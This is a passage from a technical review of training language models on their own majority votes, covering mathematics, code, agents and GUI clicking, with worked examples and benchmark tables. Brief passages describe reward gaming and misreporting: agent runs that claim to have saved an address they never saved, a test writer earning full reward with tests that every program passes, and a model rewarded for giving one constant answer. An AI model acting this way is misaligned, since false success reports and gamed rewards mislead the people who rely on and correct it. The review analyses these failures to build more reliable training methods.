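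The results of Kuhn and colleagues also give a rough idea of how many errors are stable. They sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model got the question wrong, and 1.89 when it got the question right. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it has just read, the averages were only 1.77 and 1.27. Every question has at least one cluster of answers with the same meaning, so an average of 1.77 means that at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions had exactly one cluster, and therefore zero semantic entropy. The true share could be higher, since some questions probably had three clusters or more. Answers were scored by automatically comparing their wording with a reference answer, so some of these errors may have been correct answers that shared too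 few words with the reference.

Missing a quarter of the errors may be acceptable in a warning system, but these are the worst errors to miss in training, because EMPO gives almost the full reward to a wrong answer that the model repeats in nearly every sample. An unstable wrong answer has a small cluster and receives little reward. Keeping only questions with low entropy would raise the average accuracy of the labels, but the remaining false majorities would be those on which the model's samples agree most.

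### Clustering errors in step labels

A step label depends on clustering twice, first to group the sampled answers and find the target, and then to decide whether each continuation's answer matches it. The table continues the invented diagnosis example with three reasoning steps and eight continuations from each. The experiments behind the methods above did not measure step labels of this kind.

| Step | Final answers of the eight continuations | Target embolism | Target heart attack, clusters merged | Target heart attack, strict matching |
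|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds signs of damage to the heart muscle | Heart attack four times, heart attack with artery twice, embolism once, pneumonia once | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Identifies the blocked artery | Heart attack with artery seven times, embolism once | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Blames a clot in the lung | Embolism seven times, heart attack once | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Counting the two heart attack clusters separately makes embolism the target, so both sound steps get 0.125 and the faulty one gets 0.875. Merging the clusters reverses all three labels, even though the model, the steps and the continuations stay the same. With numerical answers, this kind of inversion could happen only if the model produced a wrong answer more often than the right one. Here the model gave the right diagnosis in five samples and embolism in four, but embolism won because the clustering split the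 heart attack votes.

The last column shows that strict matching can mislabel a step even when the target is correct. If the target is "heart attack", strict matching gives the step that identifies the artery a label of zero, because seven of its continuations end in answers more specific than the target. A process reward model trained on such labels could learn to penalize steps that make a diagnosis more precise. The same could happen with a gold answer that says only "heart attack".

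A matching error usually affects only one continuation. Labeling 16 ten-step solutions with eight continuations per step takes 1,280 comparisons, so a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would make about 64 mistakes. If these mistakes were scattered at random, each would change one step's label by an eighth. But wrongly merging two different answers in the original vote can change the target for all 160 steps.

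## What can be compared in code and agent tasks?

Two programs can differ in almost every line and still do the same job, so comparing their text is a poor way to count votes. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) nevertheless rewards programs partly for textual similarity to a target program, which can penalize a correct program that is written in an unusual way. The more common approach is to run all the programs on the same inputs and group those whose outputs match. A computer can compare these outputs exactly, without the second model needed to group free-form answers by meaning.

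### Choosing a program by its behavior

AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, grouped programs in this way and gave priority to the larger groups. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (Shi, Fried and colleagues, 2022) introduced MBR-Exec, which picks the program that disagrees with the fewest others. Two programs agree only if their outputs match on every input, and a program that crashes agrees with none, so the chosen program always comes from the largest group of matching programs. With 25 samples per problem from Codex, OpenAI's model for code, MBR-Exec got 63.6% on Spider, a set of questions that the model must turn into database queries, compared with 50.8% for taking the most likely token at each step.

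Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, also had the model write tests, each with an input and the output it expected. CodeT groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by

$$|S_x| \times |S_y|,$$

where $|S_x|$ is the number of programs in the group and $|S_y|$ the number of tests they pass. Two programs that pass three tests score 6 and beat a single program that passes four. The method assumes that wrong programs rarely behave alike by chance. The table gives percent accuracy on HumanEval, 164 short Python problems, with 100 programs per problem. The middle column is the CodeT team's replication of AlphaCode's grouping.

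| Model | One random program | Largest group | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | 47.0 | 55.1 | 65.8 |
| code-cushman-001 (Codex) | 33.5 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 29.7 | 27.3 | 36.7 |

For CodeGen, choosing from the largest group was worse than choosing at random. The expected outputs helped all three models, probably because they gave each model a second chance to get the problem right. The gains were much smaller on hard problems. On the competition problems in APPS, a larger collection, CodeT raised code-davinci-002's score only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

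Tests also take more effort to write for longer problems. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allows CodeT up to 500 tests per problem on a version of HumanEval but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark. Developers can also use the agreement to discard bad tests instead of bad programs, as *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) does.

### Three programs with the same bug

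Suppose a model writes four programs that decide whether a year is a leap year. Three check only whether the year is divisible by 4. The fourth also applies the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

| Input | Output of the three faulty programs | Output of the correct program | Majority output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | leap | leap | leap |
| 2023 | not leap | not leap | not leap |
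| 2000 | leap | leap | leap |
| 1900 | leap | not leap | leap |

The four programs give the same outputs unless 1900 is among the inputs, so leaving it out hides the bug. Including 1900 reveals the difference, but the majority output for it is wrong.

CodeT does not select the correct program here. If the model writes one test for each of the four years, all with the right expected output, the faulty group scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the correct program 1 × 4 = 4. The correct program would need seven correct tests on years like 1900, in addition to the other three, to win by 10 to 9. A model that usually leaves the century rule out of its programs will probably omit it from many of its tests too.

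Running the programs does provide some evidence from outside the model. If the model comments that its program handles every year, running it on 1900 shows what it prints, or that it crashes. But the problem statement alone determines the correct output, and the vote relies on the model's own reading of that statement instead of a checker. Programs whose outputs match on a few inputs may still differ on others. Correct programs can also print different outputs and split the vote, for example when a problem accepts any valid route through a maze.

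A wrong majority output distorts step labels just as a wrong number does. If most programs wrongly print "leap" for 1900 and a developer uses continuations to label the steps of each program's written plan, the correct step "century years need a separate check" gets a label near zero, because programs completed from it print "not leap". With ten inputs, each completed program must be run ten times, which is feasible because the runs are short and have no lasting side effects.

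### The choice of inputs

Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, give credit for partial agreement. If program $i$ prints $o_{i,k}$ on input $k$, its score is

$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}].$$

Launer and colleagues discard programs that fail on any input and choose the one with the highest score. With 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 30.8% to 41.2%. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes the rule as input-only because it uses no correct outputs. But Launer and colleagues took the inputs from the benchmark's own tests, which people chose in order to expose mistakes. Inputs that a model writes may expose fewer mistakes. In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues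 (2026) tried CodeT on the same benchmark, with tests written by the model. Choosing among 32 programs from an earlier version of Qwen3-4B raised accuracy only from 26.0% to 29.1%. The selection rules and models also differ, so the inputs may not account for all of the difference in gains.

Xu and colleagues also give a real example of a missing input. The task is to add up $1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^M$ and print "inf" if the sum exceeds one billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten inputs the model had generated, including $N=2$ with $M=20$ and with $M=30$. But for $N=2$ with $M=29$, two of them printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf".

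### Agreement as a training reward

Xu and colleagues' reward is the share of inputs on which a program prints the most common output. They compared it with the benchmark's hidden tests. Programs that matched the most common output on every input still failed the hidden tests 44.2% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 51.9% for Qwen3-8B. Programs that matched on at most half the inputs failed in over 91% of cases. They conclude that low agreement is the more reliable signal. Low agreement does predict failure more accurately than full agreement predicts success, but roughly three quarters of the untrained models' programs fail anyway, so low agreement adds less information than the 91% suggests. The chance that a correct program outscores a wrong one rose from 0.71 with one generated input to 0.79 with ten, but only to 0.80 with twenty.

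Their method, ERPO, uses the reward mainly to penalize low-scoring programs. It computes the usual GRPO advantages, then ignores the half of the programs with the highest scores. It also discourages the model's output from becoming too random. The table gives percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench before and after training on the benchmark's problems. The last column gives the share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts for Launer and colleagues, and at least one of 16 for Xu and colleagues.

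| Model and training | Source | One program | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reward for matching the majority | Launer and colleagues | 30.8 → 36.9 | 48.9 → 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for agreement | Xu and colleagues | 26.0 → 27.8 | 34.4 → 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ERPO | Xu and colleagues | 26.0 → 36.7 | 34.4 → 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for agreement | Xu and colleagues | 25.6 → 26.3 | 34.6 → 29.1 |
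| Qwen3-8B, ERPO | Xu and colleagues | 25.6 → 35.1 | 34.6 → 50.9 |

Training that rewards agreement directly makes a single program somewhat better, but the model solves fewer problems overall. Launer and colleagues' trained model was still less accurate with one program than the untrained model was with a vote. They suggest that the "lucky hits" *TTRL* reported for mathematics are rarer in code because wrong programs often agree and so earn the reward.

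ERPO avoids this loss, and the gain held up in three separate runs with Qwen3-4B. It also beat ordinary GRPO that used the correct outputs of the public tests, which reached 33.8% with the same model. This doesn't show that votes are better than known outputs, because the GRPO run lacked ERPO's other changes. Some of the improvement may come from writing fewer programs that crash, since a crash earns no credit. Penalties alone don't protect against a shared bug. In the leap year example, the three faulty programs score 1 and the correct one scores 0.75, which gives the correct program an advantage of −1.73, a penalty that ERPO keeps.

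*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests. A selection rule such as CodeT's picks a group of programs, and those programs earn a reward. A test earns a reward if a selected program passes it, and more if it catches small errors deliberately introduced into that program. Without the extra reward for catching errors, the model could earn the full reward for a test that every program passes.

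Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 34.7% on Fan and colleagues' code benchmarks before training, 36.3% after training with CodeT's rule, and 39.8% with the best rule. (The 14.5% improvement in the abstract is relative.) Another standard setting of the best rule reached only 36.3%, and a developer would need some known answers to tell which setting to use. Training only the program writer, with tests from a tester that did not improve, lowered the average to 32.9%. The share of wrong programs among those selected also rose at times during training. The average reached 42.2% when Fan and colleagues used ten problems with known solutions to readjust the rule before each step and to supply some correct rewards.

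### Actions, final states and reports

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking a button or running a command, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose an agent is run several times on the same task, changing the delivery address of an order. A vote could compare three things across these runs.

| Object of the vote | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
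|---|---|---|
| Next action | Several proposals from the same point, none of them carried out | Different actions may be equally good |
| Final state | Several complete runs from the same start, and a way to compare the results | Harmless differences can split the vote |
| Final report | Several complete runs and a way to group texts by meaning | Runs may report success without achieving it |

Voting on the next action takes the least computation, but it only measures which action the model usually takes. One run may open the account settings and another the order page, and both can succeed. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent often sees only part of its environment's state. Two runs may therefore show the same screen when only one has saved the new address, so they need different next actions.

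In agent tasks, the final state is the closest equivalent of a program's output. If the address in the shop's database has changed, it doesn't matter which pages the agent visited. The developer has to choose which parts of the state to compare, since two successful runs will still differ in timestamps and browsing history. As with code, the environment provides evidence of what happened, but correctness is still judged by majority vote. If most runs change the address on the wrong order, that result is treated as correct.

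An agent's report is suitable for comparison when the task is to find something out, such as the price of a ticket. It is much weaker evidence when the task is to change something. If most runs forget to press "Save" and then report that they updated the address, the vote on reports is unanimous and wrong. A vote on the state of the database would at least separate the runs that saved from those that did not.

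### Votes on where to click

Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, apply voting to a single action, finding the place on a screenshot that matches an instruction such as "view world clock". Exact matching would fail because two clicks on the same button rarely have the same coordinates. Their method, GUI-RC, has the model draw 64 boxes, counts how many cover each pixel, and chooses the largest connected area with the highest count. If a model gives a point instead of a box, GUI-RC draws a 50-by-50-pixel square around it. Slightly different predictions can therefore count toward the same area, whereas an ordinary vote would treat two slightly different numbers as different answers.

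The training version, GUI-RCPO, samples 16 boxes and rewards each box $r_k$ by the average number of votes $v_{x,y}$ on its pixels, divided by the highest count on the screen:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{|r_k|\, v_{\max}} \sum_{(x,y) \in r_k} v_{x,y}$$

If ten identical boxes cover one button and six cover another, each of the first ten scores 1 and each of the other six scores 0.6. The formula favors small boxes, since a tiny box at the spot covered by the most boxes scores 1 even if the button is much larger. The tests would not show this, because they count a box as correct if its center lies within the target. The table gives percent accuracy. The models trained on the ScreenSpot-v2 screenshots without labels, but not on ScreenSpot-Pro, which contains professional software at high resolution.

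| Model and test | Untrained | GUI-RC (vote) | GUI-RCPO (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 20.2 | 23.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 19.8 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-v2 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 40.9 | 41.2 | 41.4 |

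The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and carry over to the unfamiliar screens. UI-TARS, which had already trained on such tasks, gained less than one point. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method can correct imprecise boxes only if the model already has some ability to recognize the target.

### Step labels when actions have consequences

Du and colleagues tested single clicks on fixed screenshots, and the code studies tested complete programs. Neither kind of test shows how accurate voted step labels would be over an agent's whole run, so the rest of this section is inference from how the methods work.

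Labeling a step by its continuations requires restarting the run many times from the same point. For a run of 20 actions, eight continuations from each of the first 19 steps make 152 in total. If each continuation ends when the run reaches 20 actions, they take 1,520 further actions, provided that the developer can save and restore the environment at every step. Otherwise, each continuation has to repeat the earlier actions first, which raises the total to 3,040. Repeating them works only if the environment responds the same way each time, which a live website may not do.

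Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, can't be undone so that the agent can try again. Sampling eight continuations from an earlier step might send the same email eight times. Developers can use a simulated mailbox or a copy of an online shop, but the labels then depend on how closely the copy behaves like the original. In earlier work, Shi and colleagues compared the text of Bash commands, which control a computer's files and programs, because the commands were hard to run in an isolated environment.

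Where a copy exists, the majority final state can serve as the target for step labels. Both routes to the new address then get credit, even if they share no actions. A vote on individual actions would give the rarer route a low label at the first click. It also wouldn't reflect the importance of actions that can't be undone. With final-state labels, if the agent cancels the order by mistake, no continuation can change its delivery address, so every later step gets a label of zero, including a sensible attempt to tell the customer what happened.

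## Which remedies make votes more reliable, and what do they cost?

A false majority misleads training in much the same way whether the votes are numbers, diagnoses, programs or final states, but researchers have tested most remedies only on mathematics with numerical answers. Some remedies count the same samples differently, some have the model look at the problem again, and some use evidence from outside the model, such as the output of a program. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the correction has to come from something other than a different way of counting.

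### Counting the same samples differently

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to act during the early period when majority answers still change. For each problem, it tracks the vote share and the flip rate, which here means the fraction of the last five steps at which the majority answer changed.

Reward scaling gives a problem less weight while its majority answer keeps changing. If the majority changed at two of the last five steps, the flip rate is 0.4 and the weight falls to 0.8. If the current majority still has more than 60% of the votes, the method multiplies the weight by another 0.7, which leaves 0.56. The weight must apply to the problem's whole contribution to the update, as it does in the paper's final formula. Multiplying only the rewards by 0.56 would change nothing in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any common factor. The weight rises again as the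 answer settles, whether that answer is right or wrong. Scaling therefore mostly makes updates smaller while the majority is unsettled, which reduces the role of luck but doesn't help a correct answer that has fewer votes than the leading one.

Minority protection, which also applies while the majority keeps changing, gives a small reward to any answer other than the majority's that has at least a quarter of the votes. In the earlier problem, where 12 has seven of 16 votes and the correct answer, 18, has four, the solutions that reach 18 just qualify. A second wrong answer with four votes would qualify too. On hard problems, often no minority answer has enough votes. On AIME 2024, *TTRL* found that the untrained model's leading answer had about 17% of the votes on average, so few runners-up can have had 25%.

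Once a contested answer has settled, the algorithm may skip the problem. If the majority's average share over five steps exceeds one half, the algorithm leaves the problem out of the update with probability 0.7, but it skips at most a quarter of the problems at a time. Skipping slows the growth of a false majority, but it slows the growth of a correct one just as much.

The scores below are percent accuracy after training on the test problems, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

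| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| Reward scaling only | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| Minority protection only | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| Skipping only | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| TTRL-Guard (all three) | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |

SCOPE, which weights votes by the model's confidence in its steps, did slightly better than TTRL-Guard on Llama, mainly because it scored 61.7% on MATH-500 against TTRL-Guard's 57.3%. Plain TTRL got 52.1%, a weak baseline, since *TTRL* reported 61.6% for the same model and Liao and colleagues use that figure as their baseline. Lin and colleagues made 30 passes over MATH-500 where *TTRL* made 10, so their interventions may partly repair damage from training too long.

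The paper's headline gain of 54% on AIME 2025 is relative. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.6% with TTRL and 24.1% with TTRL-Guard, a difference of two or three problems out of 30. Reward scaling alone reached 23.3%. TTRL-Guard seems to preserve existing abilities more than it adds new ones. On MATH-500, the share of problems on which Llama's accuracy clearly declined fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, while the share it newly learned to solve rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

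TTRL-Guard needs little extra computation. Compared with plain TTRL, each step took 3.8% longer for Llama but 29.3% less time for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because the algorithm skipped some updates. Choosing its settings is harder. Lin and colleagues varied three of them on MATH-500 and found that the defaults worked best, but they used known answers to measure this. They warn that other datasets may need different settings, and a developer without known answers can't find them this way.

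When a vote is close, a developer could also penalize only the least likely answers instead of choosing a winner. In the example, the five stray answers would get 0, and the eleven solutions that reach 12 or 18 would get 1. Each solution that reaches 18 would then have an advantage of +0.67 instead of the −0.88 it gets from an ordinary vote. This treats 12 and 18 alike, so it stops penalizing the correct answer without favoring it over 12. But if the correct answer were one of the stray ones, its advantage would be −1.48. ERPO, Xu and colleagues' method for code, similarly relies on penalties and did much better than rewarding agreement directly.

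### Rewarding rare answers

A bonus for rare answers is meant to keep the correct answer among the samples, so that something else can choose it later. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) calculates how large this bonus has to be. If $N_a$ of a problem's $G$ samples give the answer $a$, each of those samples earns an extra $c\log(G/N_a)$, where $c$ sets the strength of the bonus.

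Suppose all the samples but one agree. Each agreeing sample earns $1 + c\log\frac{G}{G-1}$, and the odd one out earns $c\log G$. The odd one out earns more if

$$c\log(G-1) > 1.$$

With eight samples, $c$ has to exceed 0.51 if the algorithm adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO normalizes it, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which reward is larger. If the algorithm adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already widened the gap between the agreeing samples and the odd one out from 1 to $G/\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.02 for eight samples. The bonus strength $c$ then has to exceed 1.55 if the model is close to collapse, or 1.38 if it still gives many different answers.

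Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that half of the untrained model's majority answers were wrong. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer had at least 95% of the votes, and left out problems that were nearly unanimous at the start. After 200 updates without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed, depending on the run. With a bonus of strength 0.6 added after the normalization, 62% to 77% collapsed. With the same bonus added before the normalization, no more than 2% collapsed in any run. A stronger bonus after the normalization also prevented collapse, at a strength somewhere between 1.2 and 1.8. So a bonus can work in either place, but a developer who moves it without changing its strength may lose the protection.

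The bonus had a cost in accuracy, as these percentages show.

| Model | One solution | At least one of 32 correct | Process reward model chooses among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.4 | – | 60.3 |
| TTRL without the bonus | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| TTRL with the bonus before normalization | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

Ordinary TTRL was best for a single solution because it concentrated the model on its majority answers. TTRL with the bonus kept more correct answers available, but the process reward model did best with samples from the untrained model. For a developer who plans to choose among many samples, neither kind of training was worth doing on these problems.

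Hwang and Hwang also prove that if the model trains on one problem in isolation, any bonus that treats all answers alike keeps the answers in their original order of probability. The bonus can keep 18 available but can't make it more probable than 12. Raising the sampling temperature does even less, since it changes only how fast the model collapses.

### A second view of the problem

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids rewarding solutions by a vote among those same solutions. In one version, another model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question, and the model in training writes eight solutions to each wording. The majority answer to the original question then determines the rewards for solutions to the rephrased question, and vice versa.

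This can expose a mistake that depends on the wording. If the model leaves out the appetizer only when the question mentions it in passing, a plainer wording may give 108 as the majority answer. But if the model misunderstands how the tip works, both wordings will probably lead to the same wrong answer. A model that answers 0 to everything would also earn the full reward on both wordings.

In another version, the votes come from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes slowly. After each update, the teacher's new parameters are a weighted average of its old ones and those of the model in training, with 99% of the weight on the old ones early in training and 99.99% near the end. The teacher needs about 70 updates to move halfway toward a changed model at first, and almost 7,000 at the end, so a sudden drift toward a constant answer hardly affects the votes. However, the teacher starts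 with the original model's misconceptions and passes them on.

Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH and on about 14,100 DAPO problems, then tested on MATH-500 and other benchmarks. Their baseline is ordinary majority-vote training on the same problem sets, not TTRL on the test problems. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model and training problems | Majority votes | Rephrased questions | Slow teacher | Both | Gold answers |
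|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 79.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 46.8 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 78.6 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 73.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 42.8 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

Rephrasing helped on MATH, but training still collapsed on DAPO, the harder set. Training with the slow teacher remained stable on both sets, in runs of about 300 updates. On DAPO, the Qwen models scored four to six points lower with either teacher-based version than with gold answers.

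Some of the benefit of rephrasing comes from having twice as many questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained with ordinary votes on both wordings of the MATH problems, they got about a third of the improvement for both models in the table. A fixed teacher helped less than one that changed slowly. On DAPO, Llama scored 42.8% with ordinary votes, 45.0% with the fixed teacher, and 49.8% with the slowly changing one.

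Both versions need 16 solutions per problem instead of eight. Rephrasing also needs a capable second model, which runs only once per question. The teacher doesn't add another model to memory because it replaces the reference model that GRPO normally keeps.

Wu and colleagues' method, SR-TTRL, has the model reconsider its own answers. It groups solutions by final answer and summarizes one solution from each group. The model then compares the summaries and picks the most plausible one, and the answer from that solution becomes the pseudo-outcome. In the example, 12, 18 and the five stray answers would become seven candidates, and the seven votes for 12 would no longer count. The method raised Qwen3-8B from 29.1% to 55.8% on AIME 2024, 9.1 points more than standard TTRL.

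Of the methods that use only the model being trained, SR-TTRL has the best chance of correcting a false majority, provided that at least one sample is right and the model identifies it as right. If the model judges the common wrong answer to be correct, the method will pick the same answer as the vote. SR-TTRL adds a summary for each distinct answer and a comparison for each problem. On hard problems, 64 samples may give dozens of distinct answers, and models have made mistakes when comparing as few as 16 responses in one prompt.

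### Running code to weight the votes

Liao and colleagues use a second model, usually the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, to check each solution. This verifier reads the problem and the solution and writes Python code to recompute the answer. If the code's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution gets five votes instead of one. Suppose three of the four solutions that reach the correct answer, 18, pass this check, and so does one of the seven that reach 12. Then 18 wins with 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 votes to 5 + 6 = 11 for 12.

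This method, T³RL, beat plain TTRL in all 15 comparisons. The table gives percent accuracy with TTRL and then with T³RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
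| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Many of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but 15 gains out of 15 are unlikely to be luck. The verifier is quite poor. Its verdicts on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were right 73.2% of the time, and it verified 51.5% of the correct solutions. Only 25% to 39% of the solutions it verified were correct, depending on the model. It must therefore also have verified between a fifth and a quarter of the wrong solutions. This gives a correct solution about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.9, so the correct answer can on average beat a wrong answer with up to 1.6 times as many solutions. That is enough to correct close votes but not large false majorities. Counting only verified solutions worked less reliably because it discards about half of the correct ones.

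With 16 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, checking raised the accuracy of the vote only from 19.2% to 20.8% on AIME and from 65.0% to 65.5% on MATH-500. About four in five AIME labels were still wrong, so better labels may not account for the whole gain in scores from training.

Liao and colleagues also measured the effects of the verifier and the code separately. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 18.3% when the external verifier only read the solutions and 20.8% when it also ran code. When the model checked its own solutions with code, it reached 16.7%, barely above TTRL. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, though, self-checking did nearly as well as the external verifier. With a half-billion-parameter verifier, a small Qwen model did worse than with plain TTRL, because the verifier often wrote code that just printed the solution's own answer.

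With 64 samples per problem, T³RL used 61% more tokens and 26% more time than TTRL. With 16 samples, it used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64 and reached 20.0% on AIME. Liao and colleagues present this as a saving, but they did not test whether TTRL might also do well with 16 samples.

Running code gives outside evidence about the calculation, but a model still has to translate the problem into code. If the verifier also leaves out the appetizer, its code will compute 96 without any arithmetic error. The check is much stronger when the problem is easy to translate. On logic puzzles about two people who each always lie or always tell the truth, the verifier wrote the statements as formal constraints and a logic solver checked them, which is close to having a true answer checker. On these puzzles, TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%.

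### Proofs and known answers

A formal proof can provide similar evidence for some mathematics problems. A model translates the problem and the majority answer into a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then tries to prove it. *Checking the Checkers* tests a method that accepts the majority answer only when there is such a proof. Average scores over nine benchmarks nearly matched those from training with gold answers. One model scored 35.40 with this method and 35.56 with gold answers.

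Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. If the translation leaves out the appetizer, a valid proof can support 96. *Checking the Checkers* reports 84.5% precision for a pipeline that translates answers and then proves them, so some wrong answers still pass. A failed proof doesn't show that the majority is wrong, since the model may not have found the proof. Requiring a proof can stop a false majority from earning rewards even when all the samples agree, but it can't supply the correct answer unless a sample contains it. Developers must also run a translation and a proof search for each problem, and many questions outside mathematics have no formal statement to prove.

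Buying some gold answers avoids the translation problem. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, gold answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. To see why the choice matters, suppose 350 of 1,000 majority answers are false. Gold answers for 200 randomly chosen problems would correct about 70 of them and leave 280. If all 200 went to problems with false majorities, 150 would remain. A developer can't identify those problems in advance, but low vote shares and frequent changes of the majority are reasonable clues.

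A known answer is most useful when the model sometimes reaches it. If no sample is correct, every reward is zero, so the known answer keeps the model from learning the wrong answer but doesn't teach it the right one. When every sample makes the same confident error, known answers can correct it only on the problems they cover, or on other problems through what the model learns from the covered ones.

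Early stopping needs far fewer known answers because it uses them only to decide when training should end. The 1% of DAPO that Shafayat and colleagues held out is about 174 problems. If the model answers each one once and gets half right, the standard error is nearly four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but not to choose between two nearby checkpoints. Sampling more solutions per problem would reduce the error somewhat.

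Early stopping limits the damage of long training, but it doesn't correct the false majorities the model has already learned. *Checking the Checkers* similarly concludes that stabilizing methods that use no outside evidence delay collapse but cannot correct a systematically wrong consensus.

### Applying the remedies to step labels

The evidence so far concerns training on final answers. No published experiment seems to have tested these remedies on step labels from majority votes, so the following suggestions are inferences from the final-answer results.

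The easiest remedy is to discard problems where the vote share is low. Requiring at least half of the votes would exclude the example problem. This also saves money, because the vote comes before the continuations, which cost far more. Shafayat and colleagues tested a similar filter for final answers by training on the DAPO problems with the highest agreement, and the model did not collapse. However, the false majorities that remain would be those with high vote shares, and their step labels would be the most thoroughly inverted.

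Instead of discarding a doubtful problem, a developer can weight its labels. Suppose the majority answer is correct with probability $\pi$, and a step's label is $q$. If the vote is right, the gold label is also $q$. If it is wrong, the gold label lies between 0 and $1-q$. When $q$ itself says nothing further about whether the vote is right, the expected gold label is between

$$\pi q \quad\text{and}\quad \pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q).$$

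With $\pi = 0.6$, a label of 0.875 becomes 0.53 to 0.58, so a step that looked excellent is close to undecided. A label of 0.125 becomes 0.08 to 0.43, a much less precise estimate of the step's quality. A developer could train on the middle of each range and give less weight to labels with wide ranges. Liao and colleagues tested weighted votes on answers, but this correction for steps is untested.

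It also makes sense to check the majority answer before generating any continuations, since correcting that one answer corrects the target for every step. Sixteen code checks are a large addition to 16 samples but a small one to the 1,280 continuations for ten-step solutions, so outside evidence adds relatively little computation to step labeling.

Fixing the labels before training keeps them from becoming constant if the model starts giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues tested this for answer labels, and training was stable. For step labels, a slowly updated teacher model like the one in *Co-rewarding* could be a compromise between fixed labels and labels regenerated from the current model.

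Finally, an expert can audit a sample by hand, for example by solving 100 problems and comparing the results with the majority answers. If 65 majority answers are right, the true rate is probably between 56% and 74%. Grouping the sample by vote share gives a rough value of $\pi$ for each range, which both the threshold for abstaining and the weights require. The expert could then judge some individual steps, separately for correct and false majorities. *Math-Shepherd* compared continuation labels with human judgments in this way, as did Xie and colleagues, but their labels came from gold answers. An audit can find errors that every sampled solution shares, but it takes expert time and corrects only the problems that the expert has solved.
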